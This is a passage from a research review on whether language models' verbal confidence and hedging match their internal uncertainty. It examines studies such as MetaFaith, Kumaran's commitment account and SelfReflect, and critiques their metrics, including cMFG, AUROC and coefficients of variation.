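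The stored judgement is only weakly related to token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in reported confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the reported confidence.

A confidence report can therefore fail to match the spread of answers even if nobody has trained the model to sound assertive. The probabilities before the answer determine how often the model names each city, while the report depends mostly on a judgement made after the answer. The evidence for this is causal, but it concerns reports that the model was asked to give. In "maybe Bournemouth", the hedge comes before the city, so it can't depend on a judgement that the model stores after naming the city.

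### Commitment to the answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the stored judgement is closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of whether it is correct. In his experiment, the model first answers a question and reports its confidence, without being told that a decision will follow. Kumaran then shows it the answer again, and the model either commits to it or abstains, which determines whether a fictitious user will see the answer or "I don't know". He compares how well the reported confidence predicts this decision with how well it predicts whether the answer is correct.

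Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B) answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. In all eight combinations of model and question set, their reported confidence on a ten-level scale predicted their later decision better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.65 for correctness and higher for the decision by a median of 0.13. The probabilities of the answer options predicted correctness better than reported confidence did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and predicted the decision about as well. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, reported confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations.

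This difference alone doesn't prove much. Suppose a model reports its actual estimate of being right and abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. The estimate would predict every decision to answer or abstain, but it wouldn't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers with an estimate of 70% would be wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of reported confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance.

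The test works only if the option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. This assumption is reasonable for the four models that answered directly, but less so for the reasoning models. Kumaran had both measures for seven combinations involving reasoning models, and in four of them reported confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did.

In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt that offered the choice. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. When Kumaran pushed the activations towards low confidence, along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to the option probabilities, the model abstained more often. This is causal evidence for the commitment account, but it comes from one model, because the two directions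 in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

A model's readiness to commit to an answer may be more of a habit than a weighing of costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for errors and found that several frontier models changed neither their stated confidence nor their willingness to answer. The penalty shouldn't affect a model's estimate of whether it is correct, but it should affect the decision to answer. Kumaran suggests that tuning could have produced this readiness by rewarding an appropriate style and level of caution without tying them closely to correctness, but his experiments don't test this.

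### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

If a model's stated confidence is a judgement of its answer, it should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (*ADVICE*, 2025) found that it hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They paired each question with several different answers and recorded the probability the model assigned to each confidence level. They compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions with no overlap. Most values were close to 0.

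A model that gives nearly every answer the top score would also produce small divergences. This is plausible, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Small divergences therefore show that the answer has little influence on the stated confidence, but they don't show why.

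Seo and colleagues also replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and models still reported high confidence. But when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's activations in Gemma 3 27B with averages from other questions, reported confidence fell to the lowest level. The studies used different models and hid the answer in different ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Kumaran and colleagues also found the storage pattern in Qwen2.5-7B.

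A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options for an MMLU question in the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly. One prompt asked about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, which may account for some of the effect.

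Even when the options came from the user, the model's confidence in all four added up to between 135% and 243% on average, although only one could be right. In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that an uncertain model tends to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. In their example, a model gives 90% confidence both to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. This tendency could explain why the totals exceed 100%, and the model's preference for its own answers would raise them further.

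To test whether models are overconfident because their stated confidence ignores their answer, Seo and colleagues trained models to report different confidence for right and wrong answers. Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but the training also taught the model which answers were right, which could have caused some of the improvement. A simpler version is more informative because it pushed the two confidence distributions apart without specifying which answer deserved more confidence. It reduced Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA to 0.09, compared with 0.23 for training on the correct answers alone. This suggests that making confidence depend on the answer helps.

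### What a single answer leaves out

When a model writes "Bournemouth", nothing in the text shows that it had a 30% chance of writing "Norwich" instead. If the model rates its confidence from that text alone, the rating can't reflect the other answers it might have given.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a typical result, in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%. The two reports can't both be right. Missing information would explain this, but so would a tendency to report high confidence in any answer, and the example doesn't show which explanation is correct.

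At least for short answers, the network contains some of the missing information. Ji and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues both trained probes that could estimate semantic entropy from the activations at the end of the question. But in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, changing the activations just before the answer didn't affect the confidence report. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also see the problem as the network failing to use information it has, because they found accuracy and stated confidence along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations.

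Missing information better explains the gap when a model has to reason for a long time. The model may be unable to tell from the question what answers ten attempts would produce, and a single chain of reasoning shows it only one of those answers. Researchers can test this by giving a model its own sampled answers and checking whether its stated confidence changes to match how much they agree.

### How the causes combine

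Most of these explanations are compatible. Rewards can raise confidence overall, while the reported confidence comes from a judgement that tracks the model's commitment to an answer more closely than the spread of its possible answers. Commitment is harder to reconcile with answer-independence, where confidence barely depends on which answer the model gave. If a model gives "Bournemouth" and "Norwich" almost the same confidence, that confidence may reflect a general tendency to stick with whatever it has written, but Kumaran didn't test this by swapping the answers.

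The clearest conflict is over whether the model lacks information about the other answers it could give, or has that information but doesn't use it. More samples would help in the first case, and a better connection between the internal signal and the words would help in the second. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) supports the second view for its reasoning tasks. Training rewarded the model for confidence that matched the correctness of its final answers, and the model became less confident when it was wrong. Analysis of the activations suggested that the signal existed before this training, which mainly improved how the model turned the signal into stated confidence.

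Nearly all the causal evidence concerns the confidence a model states when asked or whether it declines to answer. Researchers have done much less causal testing of hedges in ordinary answers, so the claim that training removes them still rests largely on evidence about what readers and raters prefer.

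## Does metacognitive prompting narrow the gap?

If a model has usable information about its own uncertainty, the right instruction might be enough to make its wording reflect that uncertainty. Metacognitive prompting asks a model to examine its confidence before or while it answers, or describes the model as able to do so. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested one version, MetaFaith, on 14 models, and it raised the average faithfulness scores of all of them. It is much less clear that the models' hedges matched their intrinsic confidence any better, because mildly hedging every answer would also have raised the scores.

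### The idea behind the prompts

Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking. Psychologists often study it by having people answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. A person's metacognitive sensitivity is how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two people each get seven out of ten questions right. One rates every answer at 70%, while the other gives 85% to the right answers and 35% to the wrong ones. Both have an average confidence of 70%, but only the second person's ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity also depends on how well people do at the task, so psychologists use a related measure, metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for performance.

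Liu and colleagues borrow the term "metacognition" for a model's ability to detect and express its internal confidence, whether or not its answer is correct. The difference between sensitivity and average confidence still applies, because a prompt could lower a model's average decisiveness to a sensible level without making it hedge the answers it is unsure of.

The phrase "metacognitive prompting" predates MetaFaith: Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao used it in 2024 for a method meant to help models understand language tasks, not specifically to improve calibration. Liu and colleagues cite that work for one of their comparison prompts, which instructs the model step by step to clarify the question, draft an answer, assess its confidence and revise the wording to match.

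### How MetaFaith works

MetaFaith uses a fixed "master" prompt to have a generator model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments) write ten different prompts meant to help any language model sound exactly as certain as it is. The master prompt ends with a description of the strategy that all ten should follow. The experimenter then gives one of these calibration prompts to the model under test as a system instruction (text that a developer places before the conversation). This requires no training and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

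Using a generator isn't essential, since prompts written by people worked about as well in early experiments. But it made it easy to produce 20 versions of each strategy, ten from each generator, and check that the results didn't depend on one particular wording.

The first of three strategies, reflection, has the model think about its confidence before answering. One of its prompts tells the model to identify the source of its uncertainty, such as missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or conflicting information, and to word the answer accordingly. The sensitivity strategy describes the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity and tells it to make its confidence an integral part of the answer. The combined strategy adds a list of 17 phrases with a number for each, from "almost certain" at 0.92 through "about even" at 0.51 to "almost no chance" at 0.07.

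One of the combined prompts tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and knows precisely how unsure it is. It requires the model to word every answer to show how confident it really is, then gives the list of phrases and numbers and instructs the model to use them explicitly to express uncertainty. If this worked perfectly, a model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 in Bournemouth would reply that there is about an even chance it is Bournemouth, and the faithfulness of the answer would rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

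The prompt contains no information about how confident the model is in any particular answer. It includes the claim that the model knows its own uncertainty, which may be false. If the model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence better after prompting, the model must be using information it already had.

The numbers in the list and some of the examples the judge uses to score decisiveness both come from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. The judge's prompt scores "little chance" at 0.129 and "we doubt" at 0.224, which match the values in the list after rounding. The combined strategy therefore gives the model part of the scale the judge applies. This is reasonable, since the survey records how people understand these phrases, but it could raise scores without any metacognition.

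### Results on 14 models

Liu and colleagues used the combined strategy for their main results because it had done best in preliminary experiments. They tested it on the same ten question sets as before. Each question also included the plain request, which tells the model to hedge its answer precisely if it is uncertain. Comparing MetaFaith with the plain request therefore isolates the effect of the system instruction. These are the average cMFG scores for eight of the models, with accuracy under the plain request and under MetaFaith:

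| Model | Task only | Plain request | Best simple prompt for each set | MetaFaith | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 50% → 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 45% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 27% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 49% → 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 31% → 28% |
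| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 48% → 45% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 32% → 28% |
| Tulu-3-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 49% → 50% |

MetaFaith's largest gain over the task-only prompt was about 0.30, for OLMo-2-7B. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of up to 61%, which matches Tulu-3-70B's rise from 0.39 to 0.63. Gains over the best simple prompt for each question set were smaller, between 0.03 and 0.14, with a median of 0.07. MetaFaith beat the task-only prompt in 133 of the 140 combinations of model and question set, and its scores varied little between versions of its prompt.

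Some of the gains come from baseline scores that look like measurement artefacts. Gemini scored 0.00 on HaluEval, the hallucination-detection test, with the plain request and 0.68 with MetaFaith. That set accounts for more than half of Gemini's average gain. On the other nine sets, Gemini averaged 0.65 with MetaFaith and 0.66 with a one-sentence request to convey its confidence as a human would. GPT-4o mini also had a very low baseline on HaluEval, but it improved from 0.55 to 0.64 on the other nine sets.

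Tulu-3-70B's baseline scores were 0.14 on MMLU and 0.13 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Both are below 0.25, the lowest score wording alone should produce if every confidence bin contains answers. These two sets account for more than a third of the model's gain, so the 61% probably overstates how much its wording improved.

Accuracy rose in nine models, stayed the same in one and fell by three or four percentage points in the other four. The average change was slightly positive, which supports the claim that MetaFaith largely preserves accuracy. But the judge marked a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. "Probably Bournemouth, though it could be Norwich" would count as correct if either city was right, so a prompt that leads a model to name alternatives could raise its measured accuracy.

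*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, describes the method less favourably. It says that metacognitive prompting depends on a model's ability to follow instructions and degrades accuracy, and it calls the improvements from existing approaches, including this one, modest. The 2025 results show a loss of accuracy only for some models.

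### What the human raters compared

Liu and colleagues also had three graduate students who work on language models compare answers written with the plain request to answers written with MetaFaith. The 120 examples covered ten questions from each of four sets, answered by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B. For each example, the raters saw three answers from each version in random order. They chose the version that conveyed its uncertainty in a more helpful, reliable and informative way, or chose a tie. They preferred MetaFaith in 83% of the comparisons and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

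Showing raters three answers was a good choice because it let them see some of the model's uncertainty. If a model names Bournemouth half the time, Norwich 30% of the time and Swindon 20%, three answers will all name the same city only 16% of the time. Raters were told to ignore whether an answer was correct, but they could consider inconsistencies between the three.

Even so, the result doesn't show that the hedges were in the right places. A rater who sees three different cities may well prefer any hedged version to an unhedged one. Expressions such as "very good chance" could also reveal which answers came from MetaFaith, even though the study hid the labels. Because the comparison was with the plain request, it can't show whether raters preferred the MetaFaith answers because of the metacognitive text or the list of phrases.

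### Twelve other prompts

Liu and colleagues ran their 12 more elaborate strategies on PopQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4) and SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The five models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives the plain mean over the five models, with MetaFaith's scores for the same models and sets added for comparison:

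| Strategy | What the model gets | Average cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request only | An instruction to hedge if uncertain | 0.58 |
| Personality | A shy and bashful character | 0.57 |
| Two stages | A second turn asking for a revision | 0.59 |
| Persona | An instruction to invent a suitable speaker | 0.60 |
| Examples | Four answers with fitting wording | 0.61 |
| Metaphor | A light bulb that dims with doubt | 0.61 |
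| Mood | A story about a recent overconfident mistake | 0.61 |
| Intent | An instruction to reflect before each claim | 0.62 |
| Filler words | Permission to say "uh" or "I guess" | 0.62 |
| Detailed instruction | A description of faithful wording | 0.63 |
| Reward | A promised reward for faithful wording | 0.63 |
| Step by step | The sequence from draft to revision | 0.63 |
| Examples with reasoning | Four answers that also work through the doubt | 0.64 |
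| MetaFaith | The combined strategy | 0.69 |

MetaFaith scored 0.05 higher than the best of the other strategies. If anything, the comparison favours those strategies, because Liu and colleagues usually tried five to ten wordings of each and kept the best one, whereas MetaFaith's score is an average over versions. Adding more examples didn't close the gap either, as 20 examples with reasoning did about as well as four in early tests.

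However, the table doesn't separate metacognitive prompts from ordinary ones. The detailed instruction says the model has a perfect internal model of its own certainty, and the intent prompt says it has strong metacognitive awareness. Both make much the same claim as MetaFaith but score 0.63 and 0.62. So telling a model that it knows its own uncertainty isn't enough to produce MetaFaith's result. The rest of MetaFaith's improvement may come from the list of phrases or the repeated emphasis on putting the uncertainty into the answer.

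### Did factual calibration methods lower faithfulness?

The factual calibration prompt Fact-and-Reflection also makes a model reflect before giving its confidence, yet it lowered cMFG sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and similar results that leading factual calibration methods harm faithfulness, but their comparison only partly supports this conclusion.

Temperature scaling is the clearest exception. For each model, Liu and colleagues chose the one temperature that gave the best ECE on 1,000 separate questions from the four test sets. Across the 16 combinations of model and test set, the average cMFG rose from 0.56 to 0.58. The largest gains were 0.09, for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU.

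The low scores for Shifting Attention to Relevance may come from a change in the confidence estimate, though Liu and colleagues don't explain how the method's estimate enters the score. Another of their tests shows how much the choice of estimate can matter. Liu and colleagues kept the plain request on PopQA and changed only the measure of confidence:

| Model | Agreement between responses | Probability of the whole answer | Shifting Attention to Relevance |
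|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

For three of the four models, switching from agreement to answer probability lowered the score about as much as the supposedly harmful method did, even though the instruction to hedge was the same. The paper also defines the probability measure as 1 minus the probability of the answer, which is high when confidence is low. If the score used that number as confidence, the scale was reversed.

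All 16 scores for Shifting Attention to Relevance and 14 of the 16 for Fact-and-Reflection are also below 0.25, so empty bins or a change in the confidence measure must explain part of the drop.

Fact-and-Reflection may still have made the wording worse, but this test can't show by how much. It is safer to conclude that improving a confidence estimate doesn't automatically improve a model's hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026) are more optimistic, suggesting that a model might achieve both kinds of calibration by using its estimate of a task's difficulty. For several models, they found that the intrinsic confidence behind a hedge was higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6.

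### Which part of the prompt helps?

To find out whether the metacognitive text matters, Liu and colleagues removed it from the combined strategy and kept the list of phrases. They tested this on PopQA with four models and also ran the other strategies there. These are averages over the prompts from both generators:

| Model | Plain request | Phrases only | Sensitivity only | Reflection only | Sensitivity and phrases |
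|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o mini gained 0.18 in total, and either part of the prompt alone produced most of that gain. The list of phrases, which doesn't mention metacognition, produced about 0.12, and the sensitivity description produced 0.15. Because the two effects overlap, the share of the gain attributed to each part depends on which one is added first.

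Liu and colleagues call the metacognitive framing crucial because adding it to the list helped every model, whichever generator wrote the prompts. The gains ranged from about 0.03 to 0.07. Because they were consistent, the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 0.73 with the combined strategy in this test and 0.68 on the same question set in the main results, an unexplained difference as large as some of the gains.

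The experiment also lacks a useful control, a third prompt that tells the model to attach "probably" to every answer without mentioning its internal state. If this prompt scored as well as the other two, the other two might work simply by making the model hedge more.

### Better tracking or just more hedging?

Hedging more can raise cMFG even if the hedges are unrelated to confidence. Take three answers with intrinsic confidences of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Without hedges, their average faithfulness is 0.57. If the model adds "likely", which scored 0.71 in the survey, to all three, the average rises to 0.66. Faithfulness falls by 0.29 for the most confident answer but rises by 0.29 for each of the other two.

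The formula for a constant hedge, 0.5 + d − d², gives the score a model would get by using one phrase from MetaFaith's list in every answer. As before, it assumes one claim per answer and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Phrase in every answer | Decisiveness in the list | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| "highly likely" | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| "very good chance" | 0.81 | 0.66 |
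| "we believe" | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| "likely" | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "about even" | 0.51 | 0.75 |

With the plain request, the 14 models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. With MetaFaith, they all rose to between 0.63 and 0.69, but a model could also score in that range by putting "very good chance" in every answer. GPT-4o mini's 0.75 on PopQA, one of the best results in the ablation, is the score it would get by calling the chances about even in every answer.

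This doesn't prove that the models hedged uniformly. If a model's decisiveness rose evenly from 0.6 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence, its wording would correctly rank all its answers in order of confidence, but its cMFG would be only 0.70. A model that said "likely" every time would score about the same.

A rank correlation over individual answers or the distribution of decisiveness could have separated the two, but Liu and colleagues report neither for MetaFaith's answers. Another check would be to shuffle the decisiveness scores among the answers and recalculate cMFG. If cMFG hardly changed, the hedges would carry little information about the particular answers they came with.

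The strongest results give some evidence that hedging tracks confidence. With MetaFaith, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.77 on MMLU and 0.79 on SciQ, higher than any constant hedge could score under the assumptions above. But these are the only two of the 140 scores above 0.75, and if some bins were empty, a constant hedge close to the model's typical confidence might have scored as high.

The instruction may also change the measured confidence, because Liu and colleagues compare each answer with 20 further responses, and a prompt that encourages doubt can affect those too. With only the plain request, GPT-4o mini answered that the author of *The New Troy* was uncertain, and almost all of the further responses gave the author as uncertain or unknown. Its intrinsic confidence was therefore 1.0, although it had named nobody. With MetaFaith, more of the further responses may hedge or mention several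 candidates. If the judge marks these as neutral, they count as 0.5, which moves the measured confidence towards the level that "about even" expresses. The score would then rise partly because the measured confidence had moved closer to what the wording expresses.

### What happened to the meaning of the hedges

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and Cohan, who measured the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedging phrase. They repeated this for four models with a metacognitive system prompt, which told the model that it had good metacognitive sensitivity and privileged access to its uncertainty. If such a prompt improves tracking, these averages should differ more between phrases, because the model would use "almost certain" mostly when its answers are stable and "unlikely" mostly when they vary.

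The opposite happened. Liu and Cohan measured how distinct the phrases were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the phrases' confidence values divided by their mean. They calculated it within each question set and averaged the results:

| Model | Ordinary system prompt | Metacognitive system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.13 |
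| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

If the phrases had a mean confidence of 0.7, Llama's standard deviation would have dropped from about 0.20 to 0.09. The phrases also became slightly worse at predicting the model's confidence in new answers from the same question set. Llama's average error rose from 0.16 to 0.20, and the errors of the other three models rose by 0.01 to 0.03. The models' rankings of the phrases didn't become clearly more or less consistent from one set to the next.

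Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model that both studies tested with a metacognitive prompt. In the 2025 study, its average cMFG rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with MetaFaith. In the 2026 study, a metacognitive prompt made its hedges less than half as distinct. Together, these results fit a general increase in hedging better than an improvement in how well the hedges track the model's uncertainty.

These results don't settle whether metacognitive prompting narrows the gap, because the question sets and prompts differed. A metacognitive prompt may also lead a model to use more phrases, and several near-synonyms with similar confidence would lower the coefficient even if the model still distinguished doubtful answers from safe ones. Liu and Cohan accept that metacognitive prompting improves faithfulness as people would judge it, but conclude that this improvement is separate from the internal confidence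 that a model associates with each phrase.

### Reasoning models

Metacognitive prompting has had less success with models that reason at length. Gani and colleagues combined MetaFaith's sensitivity description and phrase list with a request to express confidence based only on the model's own perception. Average cMFG\* barely changed under all three measures of internal confidence, while accuracy rose. They conclude that prompts effective for other models don't carry over to reasoning models.

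That conclusion may be too strong, because it rests on scores for the steps of the written reasoning. MetaFaith's prompts are about how a model words its answer, and a model could follow them in the answer while writing its reasoning in its usual style. The hedges in the answer, which is the part most users read, could have improved even though the average change in the reasoning was zero.

Liu and Cohan co-wrote both the original study and the follow-ups discussed here, and most of the comparisons use similar judge models and definitions of confidence. A test by another group would be most informative if it scored final answers, used a correlation alongside cMFG, and included a prompt that asks for the same hedge every time.

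## Does it help to reason longer or to show the model its own sampled answers?

Metacognitive prompts don't give a model information about how uncertain it is on a particular question. Researchers have tried to supply that information in two ways. One is to have the model reason at length before answering, so that other possible answers come up. The other is to sample several of the model's answers and put them in the prompt for it to summarise. The results for reasoning conflict, while summarising 20 samples helped 19 of the 20 models in the main study.

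### Reasoning before the answer

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma propose that semantic entropy is a better guide than stated confidence because it uses more computation to explore a model's possible answers. If a model has to explore its possible answers to find out how much they vary, its stated confidence should become more reliable when it writes more before answering. For example, a model that considered Norwich and Swindon in its reasoning would have grounds to doubt the answer Bournemouth. Reasoning would add little if the model already had an estimate of its uncertainty that it could report at once.

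Podolak and Verma tested whether longer reasoning improves confidence ratings, using 270 questions and DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its much larger R1. When the model answered first and then rated its confidence, the AUROC of its ratings for correctness was 0.56, barely above chance. They then made the model reason before answering, even on simple factual questions that wouldn't normally need it, and added "Wait," to prolong its reasoning. The AUROC rose to at least 0.80, and was roughly 0.85 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

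They also gave the reasoning text to a separate reader model, which estimated the confidence from the text alone. The reader's estimates and the model's own ratings had almost the same AUROC (0.841 and 0.851), but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The text therefore contains about as much information about correctness as the rating does, but this doesn't prove that the model derives its rating from the text. The reader may also have benefited from its list of candidate answers, which always included the correct one.

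Some of the improvement could come from the inserted words rather than the longer reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that words such as "Wait," and "Hmm" contribute to a model's confidence. An equal shift in confidence on every question wouldn't change the AUROC. But if a program adds "Wait," until the reasoning reaches a set length, it adds more of them on questions where the model would have stopped early, which are probably the easier ones.

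Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found a smaller gain in the same model. On TriviaQA, cutting off its reasoning lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.78 to 0.69 and raised its ECE from 0.04 to 0.15. They also compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six question sets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

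To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove the passages in which DeepSeek R1-32B explored alternatives or changed course. The model's ECE on TriviaQA went back up to 0.16, and its AUROC fell to 0.73. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence made little difference (ECE 0.06, AUROC 0.76). Considering other answers therefore helped more than introspection did, which supports Podolak and Verma's hypothesis.

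### Can a model describe its own distribution of answers?

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, set models a harder task than giving a confidence score. The model has to write a summary of all the answers it might give and how likely each one is. To score a summary, a program samples 50 answers from the model, then samples another answer and hides one of its words. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions:

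SelfReflect = average of W(p(word | summary), p(word | samples)).

Both predictions also depend on the question and on the rest of the sentence. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. The average covers all words except very common ones in 50 further answers per question. If the summary contains all the information in the samples about further answers, the two predictions match and the score is zero.

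Suppose the hidden word is the city in "The 29th largest city in England is Bournemouth", and that the judge predicts Bournemouth, Norwich and Swindon with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after reading the samples. Four invented summaries would then get these distances:

| Summary | Judge's prediction from the summary | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Bournemouth." | Bournemouth for certain | 0.50 |
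| "Bournemouth, Derby or York." | One third each | 0.67 |
| "Bournemouth, Norwich or Swindon." | One third each | 0.17 |
| "Bournemouth (50%), Norwich (30%) or Swindon (20%)." | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0 |

The second summary sounds suitably uncertain but scores worse than the flat answer, because the model would never have named Derby or York. Real scores vary much less than these because many hidden words don't depend on the city, and Kirchhof and colleagues also flatten the judge's predictions. A score can therefore only be interpreted by comparing it with a baseline.

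In their checks, the metric ranked a good summary above one that left out some possibilities or details 93% of the time, while a judge model that rated the summaries directly did so only 47% of the time. The metric also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 versus 0.72). It is noisier on single questions. On MMLU, where the exact distance can be calculated, its rank correlation with that distance was 0.65 for individual questions and 1.00 for averages over the whole set.

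### Reasoning compared with sampled answers

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 ordinary models and four reasoning models on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was the model's greedy answer, with no attempt at a summary. In one condition, the model reasoned about the possible answers and then summarised them. In another, a program sampled 10 or 20 answers and put them in the prompt for the same model to summarise. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better:

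| Model | Greedy answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 91 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 94 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 96 | 108 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 103 | 104 | 90 | 89 |

With reasoning, all four reasoning models and 13 of the 16 ordinary ones scored worse than their greedy answers. The other three, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, gained two points each. The greedy answer is a strong baseline because on many questions a model gives the same answer every time, and the best summary is then that answer alone. Qwen2.5-72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions.

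That model's sampled answers all had the same meaning on 54% of the questions, but after reasoning it still listed several possibilities on two-thirds of these. When the samples differed in meaning, it listed several possibilities on 85% of the questions, so its summaries were only slightly more likely to express doubt when the samples disagreed. Overall, 36% of all questions got an unnecessary hedge and 7% lacked a necessary one, which are two of the four cases described in the first section.

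Showing the model its samples worked much better. In the running example, a model that sees its ten replies can write that Bournemouth is the most likely answer, at about even odds, followed by Norwich and then Swindon. This wording expresses a confidence of about 0.5 in Bournemouth, which matches the model's intrinsic confidence. If all ten replies had named Bournemouth, the model could have left out the hedge.

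On a comparable set of questions, summaries that people wrote from Qwen2.5-72B's samples scored 90 and the model's own scored 88, so there may be little left to gain from better summarising. Summaries of samples also included the correct answer on 76% of questions, compared with 71% for greedy answers and 74% for summaries after reasoning. Some of that increase is automatic, because a reply that names three cities has three chances to include the right one. When every sample makes the same mistake, the summary repeats it without a hedge.

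### Why studies of reasoning disagree

The conflicting results both include DeepSeek R1-32B, so a difference between models can't explain them. Reasoning made its stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it made its summaries worse descriptions of the answers it would give. The different measures can explain this. SelfReflect penalises "Bournemouth, Derby or York" for naming the wrong alternatives, even though the phrase expresses doubt, whereas a good AUROC requires only that the model express more doubt when it is wrong. Reasoning can therefore improve factual calibration without making the wording more faithful. Gani and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning training alone doesn't improve faithful calibration.

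The order of reasoning, answer and confidence also matters. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, its confidence may apply to the conclusion of that one chain. The probability that it gives answer a when asked afresh is an average over all the chains r it might write:

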